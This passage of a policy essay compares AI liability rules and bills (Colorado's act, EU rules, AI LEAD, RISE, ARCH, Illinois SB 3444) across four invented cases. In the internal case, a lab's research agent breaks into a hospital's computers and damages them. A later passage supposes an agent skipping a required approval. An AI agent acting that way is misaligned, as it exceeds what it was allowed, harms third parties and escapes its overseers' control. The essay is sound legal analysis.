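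How much Google would owe depends on whether liability is joint and several. Suppose a jury awards the family $10m and puts 80% of the fault on Character Technologies and 20% on Google. Suppose also that Character Technologies is bankrupt and pays 20 cents on the dollar. Under joint and several liability, the family could collect the full $10m from Google. Under several liability, it would get $2m from Google and $1.6m from the bankruptcy, or $3.6m in total. Florida, where Garcia sued, mostly abolished joint and several liability for negligence in 2006.

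People harmed more recently may have a weaker claim against Google. Garcia's case relied on Google's connection to the technology the app used in its early years. According to 404 Media, Character Technologies later cut costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. Someone injured in 2026 may have been talking to a chatbot built on a model that Google didn't make. The lab that published that model may never have dealt with Character Technologies, and a claim against the lab would face the usual difficulties with open weights. The switch to a cheaper model might therefore leave the victim with no solvent company to sue.

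## Can one set of rules serve both routine and catastrophic harm?

Whatever the size of a harm, liability rules for AI should meet four tests:

- payment: a victim can collect from a defendant that has the money;
- prevention: each company able to reduce the risk has a reason to do so;
- no escape: a company can't avoid liability by relabelling its role, for example by calling itself a component supplier;
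- proof: victims can get the evidence they need.

Rules that pass for hiring and fail for power grids, or the reverse, don't serve both kinds of harm. Four invented cases help to compare the laws:

- In the hiring case, a tool built on a lab's model marks down older applicants.
- In the loan case, a lab updates a model, and scoring tools at 1,000 lenders begin to refuse people who would have repaid.
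- In the grid case, a stranger downloads a model's weights, strips out its safeguards and uses it to shut down a power grid.
- In the internal case, an agent that a lab uses only for its own research breaks into a hospital's computers and damages them. No deployer exists.

| Case | Colorado's act | EU rules | State laws on frontier developers | Ordinary American tort law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Employer pays, and perhaps the vendor; the lab may fall outside the act | Employer pays, in some countries up to a low cap | Don't apply | Mostly no claim, because the loss is financial |
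| Loan | Lenders, and perhaps their vendors, pay only if the refusals were discriminatory | Lender or scoring vendor may pay under equality or data protection law | Don't apply | Mostly no claim, because the loss is financial |
| Grid | Doesn't apply | Lab may pay for injuries and private property if the model was defective | Lab must follow its safety framework and report some incidents, but owes victims nothing | Lab may pay for injuries and property damage if publishing the weights was careless |
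| Internal | Doesn't apply | May cover injured patients if the agent was in service in the EU, but not the hospital's losses | Lab must report the incident if it kills or injures someone, but owes victims nothing | Lab pays for injuries and property damage if it was careless |

The hiring case does fairly well on the payment test. American applicants can sue the employer under anti-discrimination statutes instead of tort law, and a large employer can usually afford the award. The case does worse on the other tests, because the lab has little legal reason to remove the bias and the applicants may never get the data.

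Companies can also rearrange their roles. The Colorado General Assembly's definition of a developer leaves out a company that builds a decision tool for internal purposes, including use by affiliates, and doesn't make it available to "another person" for consequential decisions. A staffing group could have one subsidiary build a tool and a second subsidiary, with few assets, screen applicants with it. Unless a court decided that the second subsidiary was "another person," the builder would escape the state's rules for developers, and the subsidiary left to pay might not have the money.

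The internal case is the simplest for tort law, because the lab built the agent, ran it and chose its safeguards, so it has no other company to blame. But the lab holds nearly all the evidence. The hospital might learn little from reports required by the state laws, since a loss of control that injures nobody isn't a reportable incident. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a federal bill, lists loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident separately from any harm that results.

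In the grid case, the damage could exceed everything the lab owns, and the victims would struggle to prove that a missing safeguard caused it.

### One update, 1,000 lenders

The harm in the loan case is routine for each lender but large for the lab. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each lender receives 5,000 applications a month and normally refuses 1,000 of them, and that the update adds 40 wrongful refusals. Chance alone typically moves a lender's monthly count by about 28, so 40 extra refusals are easy to miss. Across all 1,000 lenders, the update causes 40,000 extra refusals a month, while chance would typically move the total by only about 900. Anyone who saw the combined figures would notice the increase, though they would have to rule out other causes, such as a recession. If nobody notices for five months and each wrongly refused applicant loses $1,500, the total loss is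 $300m, or $300,000 per lender.

Researchers call this reliance on one model *algorithmic monoculture*. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that it can make decisions worse overall, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the method each firm would otherwise use.

Monoculture can also cause the same people to be wrongly rejected everywhere. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse a particular good applicant is about 1 in 3.2 million. If all five use one model that makes the same mistakes every time, the chance is 1 in 20.

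Real systems probably fall in between. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. Their results for systems built on the same general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. In 2023, Connor Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems for text, images and speech, and found that every available system misclassified some of the same people. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly.

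American law would treat the loan case as 200,000 small disputes, most of which would fail. The thresholds for catastrophic harm are based on deaths, injuries and property damage, so refused loans would not count towards them. A lender that merely misjudges someone's credit generally owes no damages, so an applicant would have to show discrimination or some other violation. If the update raised refusals evenly across every group, most of the 200,000 people would have no claim against anyone.

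This gap weakens the argument, popular in the Trump administration, that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this view to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar.

Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough to handle new situations, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Strict liability would help the victims of the grid attack, but it would help the loan applicants only if it also covered financial losses.

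### Five designs for a general rule

Lawmakers, scholars and campaigners have suggested several ways to divide liability:

- Each company could be liable for what it controlled.
- Victims could collect everything from any responsible company, and the companies could then settle up by fault.
- The developer could be liable by default, with the deployer taking its place in some situations. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, takes this approach.
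- Developers could be immune when qualified professionals use their tools, as in the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Cynthia Lummis.
- Harm above a threshold could have its own rules, as in a model bill for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act.

The table lists the companies that would owe the victims in each case, assuming that the victims can prove what each design requires and that the first two designs cover financial losses.

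| Design | Hiring | Loan | Grid | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability follows control | Employer, vendor and lab, each for its part | Lenders, vendors and lab, each for its part | Lab, for publishing the weights | Lab |
| Full liability, then contribution | Any responsible company, for everything | Any responsible company, for everything | Lab | Lab |
| AI LEAD Act | Vendor or lab; the employer if they can't pay | Vendor or lab; the lenders if they can't pay | Lab, if the misuse was foreseeable | Lab, though the wording fits badly |
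| RISE Act | Existing law | Existing law | Existing law | Existing law |
| ARCH Act | Existing law | Existing law | Lab, without proof of fault | Lab, without proof of fault if the harm is large enough |

### Liability that follows control

This design is attractive because a company pays only for harm it could have prevented. In the loan case, the lab would be liable for releasing a bad update, the vendors for not testing it, and the lenders for not monitoring their refusals.

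A bill by Hawley and Chris Murphy applies a version of this idea to AI hacking. When Hawley announced his plans for the bill, Roll Call reported that it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the liability would be both civil and criminal. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a lab that simply tested its agent badly might owe nothing under the bill.

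The design works worst in the grid case. If courts looked only at control during the attack, the stranger would be the only defendant, and labs could avoid liability by publishing their weights. The rule also has to count the control the lab had when it decided to publish.

Agents cause a similar problem. Reed and colleagues distinguish *goal autonomy*, which only the user has, from *solution autonomy*, which the user gives to the agent. For example, a bank that tells an agent to reduce bad loans may not be able to predict how the agent will try to do so. Reed and colleagues warn that rules that rely on people to foresee and control risks may become increasingly unworkable.

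### Full liability to victims

Victims would benefit most from joint and several liability, because they would be paid in full if even one responsible company had enough money.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), another model bill, applies this rule to developers, distributors and deployers of defective frontier models. A developer would also have to keep its testing records and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against it if they were missing. A developer that blamed someone else's modification would have to prove that the modification caused the harm. It couldn't use this defense if it should have known that its release would enable the modification, such as the removal of safeguards from open weights.

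The bill would void contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's liability. Unlike Colorado's ban on indemnities, it clearly lets the developer cover its customers' liability.

Full liability is hard to enforce in the loan case. Suppose the lenders compensate all 200,000 people and the lab bears two-thirds of the fault. The lab then owes 1,000 lenders $200,000 each, or $200m in total. A small lender may decide that suing a large lab for that sum isn't worth the cost and risk. If half the lenders gave up, the lab would save $100m and have less reason to test its next update. To prevent this, the lenders would need a way to combine their claims.

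The model bill might not even cover purely financial losses. It classifies a frontier model as a product but leaves state product liability law to determine which losses count, and that law mostly excludes financial ones.

### The AI LEAD Act

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would be liable for harm caused by careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about its product. It would also be strictly liable for a defective, unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer would normally be liable only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it.

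If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay instead and can then seek reimbursement from the developer. If the developer is in court and can pay, the court must dismiss a deployer that neither modified nor misused the product.

This arrangement helps victims get paid and gives businesses a reason to avoid vendors that might go bankrupt. The bill also counts financial injury as harm, so the loan applicants could sue if they could prove that the update was careless or defective. Durbin argues that letting victims sue would force companies to design for safety (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Bexis (2025) objects that the bill's findings seem to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable. That objection to the findings is fair, but Congress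 doesn't need a verdict before it changes the law.

The wording fits the internal case badly, though Congress could easily fix it. Victims who allege a defective design would usually have to show that a safer design was possible "at the time of sale or distribution," and the lab never sold or distributed its agent.

Careless deployers are a more basic problem. A lender that ignores a strange rise in loan refusals hasn't modified the tool or intentionally misused it, so the court would dismiss the lender from the case if the developer could pay. In the earlier example of a tool with 1,000 deployers, putting all the liability on the developer led the deployers to skip their audits. Employers and lenders would still be liable for discrimination under other laws, but those laws don't cover lenders whose mistakes affect everyone equally.

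The bill also doesn't specify how to divide liability between two developers. A vendor that builds a product on a lab's model is both the developer of the product and a deployer of the model. If the flaw is in the model, the vendor could call itself a deployer and ask the court to dismiss it from the case.

The protection against insolvency works in only one direction. If a deployer that misused a product can't pay, the developer doesn't pay in its place. When both are at fault, each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." This wording seems contradictory, because joint and several liability normally means owing more than one's own portion.

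### The RISE Act

The RISE Act would protect a developer from claims over its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses the product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a description of the model's training, testing and limits, along with the instructions that shape the model's behavior. A developer that acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct would lose its immunity.

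The best argument for the bill is that the professional knows the client, has a license to lose and can check the answer. The Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) emphasizes that professionals would keep their duty to verify a system's output. In return for immunity, developers would disclose information that many now keep secret, which would help professionals check that output.

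The bill wouldn't change the result in any of the four cases, because none of them involves a licensed professional serving a client. But if Congress extended the same protection to tools that lenders use, the lab would be immune as long as it had published its documents, even though it is the company best able to find the problem. No lender could tell from its own records that the update was faulty.

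The bill's deadline for updates is also generous. A developer that discovers a serious new type of failure would have 30 days to revise its documents. It would keep its immunity for injuries that occurred during that time unless it was reckless. The bill would require it to describe the failure but not to fix it.

Neither bill has moved far. In mid-2026, Policy Soup's *AI LEAD Act* listed the Durbin and Hawley bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and its *RISE Act of 2025* listed the RISE Act in the Commerce Committee. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* also listed the Durbin and Hawley bill as introduced. The RISE Act was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

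### A separate regime above a threshold

The ARCH Act would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1bn in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could recover their full damages from any one of them. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the next five years. Deployers would not be liable under the act, though other laws would still apply to them.

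The strongest argument for the ARCH Act is that victims can't see the evidence of carelessness because it is inside a few labs, as the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) points out. Under the Act's strict liability, the victims of the grid attack wouldn't have to show that the lab was careless or the model defective. They would still have to show that the model caused the harm, and the lab may not have enough money to compensate them.

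The loan case never reaches the threshold because its losses, however large, aren't property damage. Some routine harm does, because the bill adds up deaths and injuries from a developer's models over 12 months. If a medical chatbot caused 100 separate deaths in a year, the developer would be strictly liable for all of them. The family of the first patient to die might wait months to learn whether it had to prove negligence. Whether a harm reaches the threshold therefore depends on both what people lose and how many others the same developer's models have harmed.

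Illinois SB 3444 uses a similar threshold, but to shield developers from negligence claims. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The required safety protocol can be just a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing procedures, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. If a developer carelessly released a model that contributed to 100 deaths, victims would not have to prove negligence under the ARCH Act, but SB 3444 could defeat their claims even if they proved it.

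### The case for two regimes

Damages do little to deter companies from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt everyone responsible, so the law has to require safeguards or insurance beforehand. A vendor of hiring software doesn't need the same controls as a lab whose model could help someone make a weapon.

Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages labs from investigating their own risks, and wants the government or neutral experts to make sure that labs investigate anyway. That much supervision would be unusual for a company that sorts résumés.

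A separate regime can also protect small companies. Suppose a vendor with 40 employees is 1% at fault for a $10bn catastrophe. If it were liable for the whole loss, it would go bankrupt, and its assets would cover very little of what the victims lost. Fear of such a claim might keep small companies from building on powerful models, even for safe uses. The ARCH Act's exemption for deployers avoids this.

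Another reason is that a general AI statute could disturb decades of anti-discrimination precedent. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September 2026 that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, a bill like this could override Colorado's rules on hiring tools in order to regulate frontier labs.

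In nuclear power, one of the fields that Kierans and colleagues draw on, international conventions make a plant's operator strictly liable, even when a supplier made the mistake. They also require the operator to carry insurance. The operator is closer to an AI deployer than to a developer. It makes sense as the main defendant because it has a license, an address and an insurer, all of which an anonymous person running downloaded model weights lacks. A liability regime for catastrophic AI harm therefore doesn't have to make developers bear all the liability, but whoever is liable must be able to pay.

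### The case for one regime

A lab makes one decision about how much to test a model and when to release it. It may not know whether a flaw will cause the model to reject job applicants, misprice loans or help shut down a power grid. If liability depends on the harm that results, the lab has reason to concentrate on the flaws that fall under the stricter rules.

A single negligence standard can already adjust to the size of the risk, because reasonable care requires more precaution when more is at stake. A court could expect a lab to spend $10m to prevent a likely $300m loss and far less to prevent a $1m one, without needing a threshold. The Trump America AI Act, a March 2026 discussion draft, takes a similarly broad approach. It would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes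 to AI Liability* (2026).

Routine failures can also provide early warnings of catastrophic ones. An agent that skips a required approval in a bank's software might do the same at a power company. If one agency collects reports on discrimination and another on catastrophic risk, both may miss the pattern.

People also worry that a divided system may make whichever party it leaves out careless. If the law puts catastrophic liability on developers, for example, deployers may take fewer precautions. Suppose a power company lets a model operate its switches without human approval, and a blackout follows. Under the ARCH Act, victims could still sue the company for negligence, but they would have little reason to if they could collect from the model's developer without proving fault. The bill lets the developer seek contribution only from other developers, so the power company might pay nothing.

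The opposite worry is that rules on deployers let developers escape liability. A lender pays for a flaw it can't see, and no single lender has enough at stake to investigate the developer. The Future of Life Institute says that developers also use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies, though it gives no figures. Some proposals would address this by making developers easier to sue. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

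Both worries are justified when a law names only one party. There is a strong case for separate *advance* duties, because damages can't replace safeguards against a loss too large for anyone to pay. The case for separate rules on who compensates victims is weaker, because capping the small vendor's liability would give it the protection it needs from a $10bn claim without exempting a careless power company. The ARCH Act could keep its strict liability and let labs recover part of what they pay from careless deployers. This would address most of the worry about power companies, but the loan applicants would still need a law that treats a wrongful refusal as a loss that must be compensated.
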